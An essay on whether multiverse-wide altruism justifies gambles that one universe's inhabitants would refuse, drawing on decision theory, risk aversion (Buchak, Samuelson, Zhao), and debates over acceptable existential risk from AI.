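# Multiverse-wide altruism as a reason to take risks that one universe's inhabitants would refuse

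## The gamble and the other universes

Multiverse-wide altruism is the view that welfare matters equally wherever it occurs, including in universes we could never reach. A universe here is a region or world whose inhabitants can neither affect nor be affected by the inhabitants of any other, and the multiverse is all the universes together. Multiverse-wide altruists want the total welfare of the multiverse to be as large as possible. They seem to have a reason to want every universe to take certain very large risks, which have good results on average but a real chance of ruin, even though the people in each universe would refuse to take them. This problem belongs to both ethics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain.

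In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a gamble of this sort to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to charity. Their conversation is transcribed in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried had already agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who, like Jeremy Bentham, judges acts by the total happiness they produce. When Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be neutral about risk where social welfare is at stake, Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

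Bankman-Fried never explicitly accepted the offer. He first asked whether the two Earths would be in "noninteracting universes". He was worried about double counting, because if the second Earth were in our own universe, people might have settled that spot eventually anyway, and the copy would add less than a full Earth's worth of value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried remarked that one could hardly know such an offer was real, but set the doubt aside with "take the pure hypothetical", and both men then talked as though he had accepted. Cowen moved straight on to playing the game repeatedly, which raises a separate difficulty. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reprinted the passage beneath a report of Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud, at which Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as a man willing to flip a coin over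 whether life on Earth continues. Kaplan also said that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use. His crime was using that money, which has no bearing on whether his answer to Cowen was right.

Cowen's game stakes everything on a single toss, and the other universe is only where the prize appears. In the argument for multiverse-wide risk-taking, the other universes already exist and are full of people, and each has its own toss.

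### One universe and a million

In this example, a universe has a value of 1, counting everything good and bad that will ever happen in it. Its inhabitants can keep that value for sure, or they can take a gamble with a 60% chance of raising it to 2 and a 40% chance of reducing it to 0, meaning that everything worth having is gone.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For the gamble, that is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, compared with 1 for staying put. The margin in Cowen's game was much smaller, with an expected value of 1.02. The figure of 1.2 is an average, and each universe actually gets either 2 or 0.

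The gamble's payoffs are measured in units of value, so the 2 stands for twice as much of whatever matters, after any diminishing returns. A common objection about money therefore does not apply. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin argued that Bankman-Fried was wrong to treat two billion dollars of donations as twice as good as one billion, because a donor funds the best projects first and later money goes to weaker ones. That seems right about money, but Constantin grants that one should take the coin flip if the value really does double.

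A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, while a risk-averse person sometimes prefers a safer option with a lower expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, illustrates the difference with a rescue. You can either save one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, one of which saves 38 people while the other 36 save nobody. The wheel saves slightly more than one person on average, but many thoughtful people would still choose to save the one.

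A theory can include that caution in two standard ways, and either can justify refusing the example gamble. The first makes each further unit of value count for less than the one before. If a universe of value v scores the square root of v, the gamble scores 0.6 × √2, about 0.85, and keeping 1 scores 1. The second, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, keeps the values unchanged and gives the better outcomes less weight than their probability. If a 60% chance of the good outcome gets a weight of 0.6 squared, or 0.36, the gamble is worth 0.72, which is also less than 1. A risk-neutral critic could not point to a mistake in either calculation, because both use the same facts as the critic and express a different attitude to them.

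Now suppose that a million universes face this choice and all of them gamble, each with an independent toss. About 600,000 universes flourish, and about 400,000 are lost with everyone in them. The standard deviation of each count is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 490, so the number that flourish will nearly always be within 1,500 of 600,000. The total value of the multiverse rises from 1 million to about 1.2 million, with a standard deviation of about 980.

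For the people inside any one universe, the gamble is a 40% chance of losing everything, however many other universes there are. An altruist who looks at the total across all universes knows in advance, to within a fraction of a percent, how much the multiverse will gain and how many universes will be destroyed. To the altruist, the gamble looks more like a trade than a risk, with about 400,000 universes destroyed so that about 600,000 can double.

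### Where other universes might come from

Physics offers several candidates for other universes, which *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark, 2007) sorts into four levels. The least exotic are distant regions of our own space. If space is infinite and matter fills it more or less evenly, there are infinitely many regions as large as the one we can observe, with the same laws of physics but different histories. Some of these regions are exact copies of others. By Tegmark's crude estimate, the distance in metres to your nearest exact copy is a number with about 10^29 digits.

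Astronomers can test only indirectly whether space is endless, by measuring its curvature. Space that curves back on itself like the surface of a ball has a finite volume. A review, *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), reports that most measurements of the later universe give no robust evidence of curvature, and that data from the Planck satellite have historically been the outlier. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), which uses a large survey of galaxies, also finds space consistent with flat. Adding data from the cosmic microwave background moves that estimate about 2.4 standard deviations away from flat, toward an open geometry, which is also endless in the simplest models. These results don't prove that space is endless, because a flat space can still join up with itself like a doughnut, and a very slight curvature would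 escape measurement.

Regions this far apart stay out of contact only as long as the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Tegmark points out that if the expansion slowed, a traveller could in principle eventually get from one to another. Because of the acceleration, there is a distance beyond which light emitted today will never reach us. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in very deep telescope images, such as the Hubble Deep Field, are now past that distance, and we see them only by light they emitted long ago.

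A second kind of other universe comes from inflation, the theory that space stretched extremely fast very early on. In many versions of the theory, the stretching stops only in patches, and each patch becomes a bubble that is endless inside, perhaps with different physical constants. The space between the bubbles keeps stretching too fast for even light to cross it.

A third kind comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a chance event divides the present world into branches. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than a thousand researchers, 15% favoured this interpretation, according to The Debrief. Physicists commonly hold that branches cannot exchange messages. *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (Violaris, 2026) describes an exception, but it needs an outside experimenter who can run a sealed laboratory, with the person inside it,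 backwards and forwards at will, and no one has that sort of control over an inhabited universe.

At Tegmark's last and most speculative level, every mathematical structure exists physically as a world with its own fundamental equations. His survey *Parallel Universes* calls these worlds completely separate. A philosopher can also skip the physics, suppose that there are other universes, and ask what would follow. Much of the argument needs only that supposition, but anyone who wants to act on the argument needs some confidence that the universes are real.

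Several of these theories imply infinitely many universes. If infinitely many universes each hold some positive value, the total is infinite whether they gamble or not. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that the mathematics "works really nicely as long as all the numbers are finite", and that he knew of nobody who had thought about the infinite case and come away happy. Wilkinson offers a partial solution, which is to add up the value inside a sphere around some starting point and let the sphere grow. One outcome is better than another if, for every starting point, its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. Under that rule, if the tosses are independent, the option with the higher expected value turns out better with probability 1. The argument can also avoid the problem by assuming only a million universes, which is enough to state it.

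### The argument in steps

No single author seems to have set out the whole argument, but its parts are in print. Put together, they run as follows.

1. Value adds up across universes, and the multiverse is better the larger the sum.
2. All universes count equally.
3. The risks are independent: how the gamble turns out in one universe says nothing about how it turns out in another.
4. Whoever chooses in one universe is in some sense choosing for all of them.
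5. So each universe should take the gamble.

A risk-neutral altruist could skip premises 3 and 4. An expected value of 1.2 beats 1 even in a single universe, so Bankman-Fried didn't need other universes to reach his answer. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to persuade someone risk-averse that the multiverse as a whole runs almost no risk, so caution about the total gives no reason to refuse the gamble.

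Wilkinson assumes the first two premises, which are familiar in ethics but rule out some views. Someone who cares about how value is distributed, as well as its total, will count it against a multiverse that 600,000 of its universes have 2 and 400,000 have nothing. The third premise is partly a question of fact. If the gamble's success depended on a law of nature that is the same everywhere, all million universes would win or lose together. The expected total would still be 1.2 million, but there would be a 40% chance that nothing was left anywhere.

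Premise 4 is the odd one, because by definition nothing done in one universe affects another. An online essay, *Biting the bullet on Pascal's mugging*, approaches it through a god who rules many separate worlds. On each world, the god can save one life for certain or take a small chance of saving so many that the expected number saved is more than one. With enough worlds, gambling on all of them is almost certain to save more lives than gambling on none. So somewhere between none and all, there must be a point where gambling on one more world is an improvement. If each world instead has its own god, a local god who knows that the others have brought the number of worlds gambled on exactly to that point faces the same choice as the universal god did, and should gamble.

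The essay then argues that the local god should gamble even if there are no other worlds, because it would be absurd for the right choice on one world to depend on worlds that the choice cannot affect. But someone convinced that a lone world should play safe can use the same principle to conclude that every world should play safe, however many there are. They would then have to explain why a universal god should pass up an almost certain gain.

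Wilkinson's argument for premise 4 does not require a god. The cosmos probably contains a vast number of decision-makers who resemble us and face similar choices, and what one of them chooses is evidence of what the others choose. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an option by what choosing it is evidence for. Someone considering the gamble should therefore evaluate it as one that a great many similar agents take too. Over that many repetitions, most forms of risk aversion lead to the same choices as maximizing expected value. Wilkinson leaves open whether to accept this result, since a reader who finds risk neutrality absurd can treat it as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

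The main objection to the argument is that the larger total does not compensate the people in the 400,000 lost universes, who give up everything and get nothing from the gains elsewhere.

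## Why the people of one universe would refuse

The example gamble has a higher expected value than staying put, but the inhabitants could have at least three reasons to refuse it. The prize might go to other people. It might go to them but be worth less to them than a doubling. Or they might accept the values as stated and still weight the bad outcome by more than its probability. A multiverse-wide altruist can't answer all three reasons in the same way.

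### A prize that goes to someone else

In Cowen's game, winning creates a second Earth, and the people on the first Earth gain nothing from it. The same is true of the example gamble if the universe doubles in value by having twice as many people, each as well off as before. An inhabitant who cares only about their own life then gives up certain survival for a 60% chance of it and gets nothing in return. They don't have to be risk-averse to refuse, because no possible result is better for them than not gambling. They would refuse even if the chance of survival were 99% or if winning created a thousand new Earths.

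Hardly anyone cares only about themselves, and inhabitants who gave enough weight to the new people would accept the risk. But the selfish inhabitant and the altruist disagree because they want different things, not because either is making a mistake about the odds that the other could correct. Adding more universes wouldn't persuade the selfish inhabitant, who doesn't care about the people in them.

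A universe could also double in value if the people already in it lived twice as long. If everyone has 40 years left and winning makes it 80, the gamble offers 48 years on average. Many people would still refuse it, even though the person who runs the risk is also the one who gains.

### Diminishing returns

Nick Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that most people would refuse a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them at once on tails. They might still refuse if the offer included an extra $10,000 or an extra year of life. One explanation is that additional years are worth less the more years you already have. Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise get 30 than to someone who would otherwise get 1,390.

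The square root is a simple curve with this shape. It gives the example gamble an expected score of about 0.85, compared with 1 for declining it. Someone who scores outcomes this way won't risk everything for a doubling unless the chance of winning is above 1/√2, about 71%. At 60%, they would want a prize of at least 2.78 instead of 2.

A different curve can change the answer. For his own calculations, Bostrom uses a gentler one from health economics, in which utility rises roughly as the 0.74th power of healthy years. On that curve, the coin flip scores about 0.84, compared with 1 for declining, so a person would turn it down. The example gamble scores 0.6 × 2^0.74, or 1.002, almost the same as declining. Diminishing returns to years of life are therefore a rather weak reason to refuse a 60% chance of a doubling, unless the returns diminish faster than Bostrom's figure suggests.

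The altruist's answer also depends on what the curve measures. In the example, the 2 stands for twice as much of whatever matters. But if a doubled lifespan is worth only 1.41 times as much to the person who lives it, winning raises the universe's value to 1.41, and the altruist has to use that figure too. If a million universes gambled, their total value would fall from a million units to about 849,000, so the altruist should agree with the inhabitants and advise them to refuse.

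Diminishing returns make the altruist and the inhabitants disagree only if the value really doubles and the inhabitants care less about the second unit than the first. Caring less about the second unit is an attitude to value, and someone who adds up value across universes needn't share it.

### Extra weight on the bad outcome

Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows for caution without changing how much each outcome is worth. In a lecture transcribed by the Global Priorities Institute (2019), she describes a gamble as a series of possible improvements. A gamble with equal chances of yielding 1, 2 or 3 units offers a certain first unit, a two-thirds chance of a second and a one-third chance of a third. The standard theory multiplies each unit by its probability and adds the results, which gives 2. Buchak argues that rationality doesn't require this weighting, and that someone who cares most about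 how things turn out if they go badly can reasonably give the uncertain units less weight than their probabilities.

The general formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement in turn. If the outcomes from worst to best have values u₁, u₂, … uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the value of the gamble is

u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

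The function r turns the probability of doing at least that well into a weight. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, and the three-way gamble is worth 1 + 4/9 + 1/9, or about 1.56.

In the example gamble, the worst outcome is 0 and the only possible improvement is 2 units, with probability 0.6. If r(p) = p², then r(0.6) = 0.36, and the formula gives 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, as before. The inhabitants in effect give ruin a weight of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, although they know its probability is 0.4.

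Buchak thinks of r as a balance between two virtues, prudence and venturesomeness. Any r that meets the formula's conditions is consistent, but she doesn't think every such r is reasonable. It would be unreasonable never to cross a street because a car might hit you, and also unreasonable to jump out of an aeroplane with a homemade parachute.

A moderately cautious r is enough to refuse the example gamble. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) uses the family r(p) = pᵏ, where a higher k means more caution. Anyone with k above about 1.36 would refuse the gamble. Pettigrew calls a k of 1.5 moderate and illustrates it with a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than have a 50% chance of seeing 100. That birdwatcher would value the example gamble at 0.93 and refuse it.

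When the only possible outcomes are a prize or nothing, squaring the probabilities leads to the same choices as taking square roots of the values, so the thresholds of 71% and 2.78 are the same in both. The two methods differ once part of the value is safe. If we add 100 units to every outcome, the square-root scorer compares 10.06 for the gamble with 10.05 for staying put, and accepts. Buchak's formula gives 100.72 against 101, so the refusal stands, whatever amount we add. An altruist could therefore persuade the square-root scorer by pointing to enough value that is safe somewhere else, but would need a different argument for a follower of Buchak, about many gambles taken together.

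### When caution favours extinction

In the example gamble, ruin is the worst possible outcome, so giving extra weight to the worst outcome favours refusing the gamble. Pettigrew considers a case where something worse than ruin is possible. He is criticising longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. In his model, humanity has four possible futures, and one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column below is calculated with Buchak's formula, using k = 1.5.

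| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years, nearly everyone very happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| A billion years, nearly everyone in misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future adds a hundred times as much expected value as the miserable one takes away, but under Buchak's weights the miserable future takes away nearly five times as much as the happy one adds. A donation that reduces the risk of extinction makes both futures more likely. So Pettigrew concludes that someone who cares about total happiness and has a k of 1.5 or more should give instead to an imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful end to humanity.

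He then argues that even people who are not risk-averse should do the same. In his example, eight hikers are climbing a mountain roped together, and if the leader falls on the next stretch, they will all be badly hurt. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five of the group would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when a choice could harm people, the views of the more cautious among them should count for more. This adapts Buchak's principle that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as cautiously as is reasonable. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to take the result to refute longtermist values or the ethics behind them, but he is agnostic himself.

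If he is right about the hikers, the argument for multiverse-wide risk-taking faces a serious problem, because an altruist choosing on behalf of a universe would have to be roughly as cautious as its inhabitants, however many other universes there were.

In the published reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) challenge this step by asking why anyone should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is only a person's judgement about how to pursue their goals, others have little reason to adopt it, except perhaps that person's elected representatives or legal proxies. The alternative is that the attitude reflects what is good for the person, and they show that this view leads to problems.

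Their example has two people, Ann and Bob, who are both risk-averse in a way Buchak's theory allows. Each would rather have a small benefit for certain than a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. Each would also rather have a 1% chance of the large benefit than a 2% chance of the small one. One policy gives Ann the certain small benefit and Bob the 1% chance of the large one. The other gives Ann the gamble and gives Bob the small benefit in exactly the 2% of cases where Ann doesn't get it. Both prefer the first policy. But under either policy, there is a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other gets nothing. The policies differ only in who gets what, which shouldn't matter to an impartial policymaker.

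Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best solution is to deny that people's preferences about risk reflect their interests. A multiverse-wide altruist would welcome this view, because they could then override the inhabitants' caution without overlooking any of their welfare. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that one could reasonably reject the argument.

Another explanation they offer is that the leader of the hikers should turn back because going on would expose the others to serious harm they haven't agreed to. This fits other cases better than Pettigrew's principle does. For example, it seems fine to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how cautious the patient is. They don't claim that there is a duty to avoid risks of harm without consent, only that it would explain the intuition more naturally. But if there is such a duty,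 it gives the inhabitants an objection that doesn't depend on any formula for risk.

Attitudes to risk are even harder to use when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose you can have a child now, who will have a risky life and grow up timid, or a different child later, who will have a safe life and grow up bold. If you go by the attitude of the child you have, you should have made the other choice either way, because the timid child would favor the safe life and the bold child the risky one. A gamble that could create a new population raises the same problem, since its members' attitudes to risk exist only if the gamble succeeds.

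On extinction, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a cautious person has better options than Pettigrew's foundation, such as working to prevent permanent totalitarianism or anything else that might make a long future miserable. If both reduce the risk of misery equally, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. And since people won't all stop having children voluntarily, hastening extinction would probably take something like war or engineered disease, which could make a miserable future more likely. This seems a good answer to Pettigrew's practical conclusion, but it doesn't undermine Buchak's formula as a reason for people to refuse a gamble with their own world.

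### How much risk people will accept

Some writers have said how much risk to the whole world they would accept in return for advanced AI. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

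Some readers took this for an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, though he gave a similar figure, about 2%, for the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it was about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. He had also long thought that the chance of some existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war or climate change for example, was much higher than 2%.

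A Faust parameter depends on the prize as well as on the person's caution. A risk-neutral person who would accept at most a 2% risk of ruin thinks that winning would make the world about 2% better. The same person would accept up to a 50% risk to make the world twice as good, and someone who squares the probabilities would accept up to 29%. So we can't infer from Aaronson's 2% how he would respond to the example gamble, where the risk of ruin is 40% but the prize is as large as everything at stake.

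Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström grants that nobody should mind a risk of 10^−30, so the limit of acceptable risk must be somewhere above that, but he doesn't say exactly where. A one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He puts the limit far below the present risk from AI, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a 2% limit separately to each new AI model, because after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

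The taxi driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Häggström complains that the heads of AI companies have asked almost nobody. But he sees why medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to extend to a whole planet. No large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto, but without one some people will bear risks they never agreed to. He settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. By that standard, it matters a great deal that most inhabitants of a universe would vote against the gamble, and showing that the multiverse would gain from it doesn't mean they have consented.

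### When staying put is also fatal

Bostrom argues that refusing is not safe for people alive today, though it seems safe in all these cases. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless something changes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might change this by curing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

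The simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely and live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. The limit falls to 33% if success extends the 40 years only to 60.

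The cautious scoring rules that reject the example gamble lower the 97% limit only to 83%, whether they take square roots of the two lifespans or square the probability of success. Impatience has a much larger effect. If people discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44%.

Even then, launching at once may not be best. If the danger starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining danger by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years in the version of the model without discounting. The inhabitants wouldn't all want the same delay, since the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young. In the example gamble, nobody can wait for better odds.

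In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replied that ordinary people would find such odds absurd. He thinks most wouldn't accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, but he argues plausibly that people care about more than the length of their own lives. He himself cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's model leaves out. The comparison with surgery doesn't account for this, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves children, friends and a world behind. Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he has left the interests of possible future people for later work.

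Counting the people who might live later could reverse the advice. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for their sake if it makes extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. So with AI, selfish people may want to gamble while altruists want to wait. In the example gamble, keeping 1 already secures whatever future the universe would have had, and waiting can't improve the odds, so altruists don't have this reason to refuse.

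## How many separate gambles add up to an almost certain gain

A cautious person who refuses the example gamble for one universe may still want a million universes to take it, because the average result of many independent gambles tends towards the expected value. More exactly, by the law of large numbers, the probability that the average misses the expected value by more than any fixed margin, however small, shrinks towards zero as the number of gambles grows.

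In the example gamble, each universe ends with 2 or 0. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96. The variances of independent results add up, so the total for N universes has a variance of 0.96N and a standard deviation of about 0.98√N. The expected gain over playing safe is 0.2N, so it grows faster than the standard deviation as N rises.

Gambling everywhere turns out worse than playing safe everywhere if fewer than half of the tosses succeed. The chance of that falls quickly:

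| Universes | Expected gain | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of ending below playing safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.1 | 17% |
| 100 | 20 | 9.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 31 | less than 1 in 10 billion |

Any loss is also likely to be small. If 100 universes gamble and end up with less than the 100 units they would have had by playing safe, the average shortfall is about 5 units. The chance that all 100 are ruined is 0.4^100, or about 1 in 10^40.

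### When a cautious planner changes sides

Suppose a hypothetical planner chooses for every universe at once and is cautious about the total. We can then ask how many universes there must be before a planner with a given amount of caution would accept the gambles. Whether a person in one universe should reason like this planner is a separate question.

Suppose the planner scores a total by its square root. With one universe, gambling scores 0.85 and playing safe scores 1. With two, gambling in both scores 1.399, slightly less than the 1.414 for playing safe in both, but the best plan is to gamble in one and play safe in the other, which scores 1.439. With three, the best plan is to gamble in all of them, which scores 1.800, compared with 1.732 for playing safe in all of them.

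A planner who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² needs more universes. The square of a probability is the chance that two independent attempts both succeed, so this planner in effect values the whole gamble at the average of the worse result from two runs. For one universe, the worse of two tosses is 2 only 36% of the time, which gives the 0.72 from before. With many universes, the two runs come out almost the same, so using the worse one makes little difference. Seven universes that gamble are worth 6.966 to this planner, slightly less than the 7 they could have kept. Eight are worth 8.063, so the planner accepts. For a million universes, the planner's caution lowers the value by only about 550 units from an expected total of 1.2 million.

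In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson makes the same kind of calculation about medicine. A physician considers a treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2. With r(p) = p², treating one patient is worth −0.25, so the physician declines. Treating two still has a negative value, but treating three is worth about 0.09. For 100 patients with independent results, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is 0.04%.

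Stefánsson's physician needs three patients, while the universes' planner needs eight universes, because the treatment is a better bet. Its expected gain is a third of its standard deviation, compared with about a fifth for the example gamble. Stefánsson also considers a planner who weighs each unit lost from the total three times as heavily as a unit gained. That planner declines one treatment, is indifferent to two and accepts three. A planner with the same attitude would decline the example gamble for up to five universes and accept it for six.

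These planners apply the same rule, with the same attitude to risk, to one universe and to many. The rule gives a different answer for many universes because the total is more predictable.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

Not every cautious person can be persuaded this way. In his 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet at lunch. They could choose a side of a coin, and he would pay them $200 if it came up and take $100 if it didn't. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The bet has the same odds as Stefánsson's treatment, with dollars in place of wellbeing.

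Samuelson thought the colleague was making a mistake. He proved that if someone maximizes expected utility and would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way, they should refuse any series of such bets. The proof works backwards from the last toss. They would rather not take that toss, whatever has happened before it, so a series of two tosses is no better than one, which they would also refuse. The same reasoning rules out three tosses, four or a hundred.

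The theorem applies only to someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned that a long series might be worth taking if a single bet becomes acceptable once the person is richer. The square-root planner, for instance, would accept a single example gamble if about 0.4 units or more were safe elsewhere. It can therefore refuse the gamble for one universe and accept it for three without contradiction.

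Other planners would refuse the gamble whatever amount they started with. Suppose each further unit of value counts for only 60% as much as the one before. A single gamble starting from nothing then scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.96, compared with 1 for playing safe. With any other starting amount, both scores shrink in the same proportion, so the planner still refuses. Samuelson's theorem then implies that this planner should refuse the gamble for a million universes too. But on this scale the first ten units provide more than 99% of all the value there could ever be, so a million flourishing universes are hardly better than ten, which is a strange view for someone who claims to care about every universe.

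People who follow Buchak's theory don't maximize expected utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They can refuse a single gamble at every level of wealth and still accept eight of them together. Samuelson's colleague may have reasoned this way, although he assured Samuelson that he accepted expected utility.

Samuelson also warned against choosing whatever will more probably leave you better off. Someone following that rule would take a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. They would also accept the example gamble for a single universe, since its chance of success is 60%. Worse, the rule can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. A small chance of ending up behind is therefore not enough to justify gambling. The planner must consider how bad the unlikely results would be, which the cautious formulas take into account.

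He also objected that an insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles the most it could lose. The risk to each owner falls only if the company also takes on more owners, so that each has a smaller share in more ships. The colleague should therefore have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. A million universes that gamble are like a million full-size bets. Each universe stakes everything it has and can't own a share in the others, so no universe's own risk falls.

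### Many different choices

The gambles don't have to be identical. Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, considers long series of varied choices in which the riskier option always has the higher expected value. In one of his cases, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. But if 100 cities each faced this choice and their results were independent, the risky policy would have less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people overall.

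Zhao realises that this alone won't convince someone who is risk-averse, so he relies on a theorem about expected utility. If the series is long enough, anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer to take the option with the higher expected value every time. "Extraordinarily risk-averse" here means that a person's utility falls exponentially, or faster, as outcomes get worse. One such person would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1 in 10^30 chance of losing $100. The planner who counts each unit at 60% of the last has the same kind of utility curve.

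Zhao's result also holds for a mixture of different gambles, as long as the risks are independent and no single choice has stakes so large that it dominates the total. This makes the argument more realistic for the multiverse, where other universes are unlikely to all face the same choice between 1 and a 60% chance of 2. Some might have better odds and others a smaller prize.

That last condition fails for a universe considered alone. The example gamble stakes everything the universe has, so no other choice its inhabitants make could offset a loss. Stefánsson makes a similar exception for catastrophes. You can't treat gambles as a bundle if losing one prevents you from taking the others or enjoying their gains. He points out that people who expect many good gambles in future have more reason to avoid extinction now, because they would lose the chance to take any of them.

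If there are many universes and one is ruined, the inhabitants of the others can still take their own gambles and keep their winnings. With a million universes, each gamble puts only a millionth of the total at stake. A risk far too large to average out within one history can therefore average out across many separate ones.

Zhao also sets aside choices that would break a moral constraint, including any constraint against actively imposing a risk of harm on people. His argument therefore doesn't answer the objection that the inhabitants haven't consented.

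### Tomasik's red and blue buttons

Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, seems to have been the first to bring other universes into this reasoning, in *Why Maximize Expected Value?* (2007, last revised 2016). He begins with an ordinary example of the law of large numbers. A medical team has a fixed budget to ease the deaths of people with an incurable disease. It can buy a drug that will certainly help 4,900 of them, or 10,000 doses of a cheaper drug that each have a 50% chance of working. The cheaper drug helps 5,000 people on average, with only about a 2% chance of helping fewer than 4,900.

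He then looks for a case in which the gamble happens only once. You are the only sentient being in existence, and tomorrow two million people will appear, be tortured for an hour and vanish. You can press one of two buttons, and you will never get another try. The blue button will certainly spare one person. The red button has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing all two million, so it spares two people on average but will almost certainly spare no one.

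Tomasik would press the red button anyway, because he thinks the possible good is too great to pass up. He also argues from the many-worlds interpretation that if a quantum event determines whether the button works, every possible result happens in some branch. In a small fraction of the branches, you spare two million people. The expected value then describes what happens across the branches as well as what might happen in yours. This doesn't require the law of large numbers, since a single quantum event produces all the results in fixed proportions.

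If each universe has its own independent toss, it would take a very large number of universes to make red almost certain to do better than blue. If a million universes pressed red, there would be a 37% chance that it failed in all of them, while blue would have spared a million people for sure. With ten million universes, the chance that red did worse than blue would be about 3%. The example gamble needs only 100 universes to get below that 3%, because its chance of success is so much higher.

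Tomasik qualifies the argument in two ways. First, branches have weights, so we can't simply count them, and if we have to assume that those weights should guide our choices, we are close to assuming what the argument was meant to prove. Second, the argument applies only to physical chance. Much of our uncertainty about the future is ignorance, and a probability that expresses ignorance may be very different from the real share of branches. If an expert gives a plan a 60% chance of success, the plan might work in nearly every branch or in hardly any.

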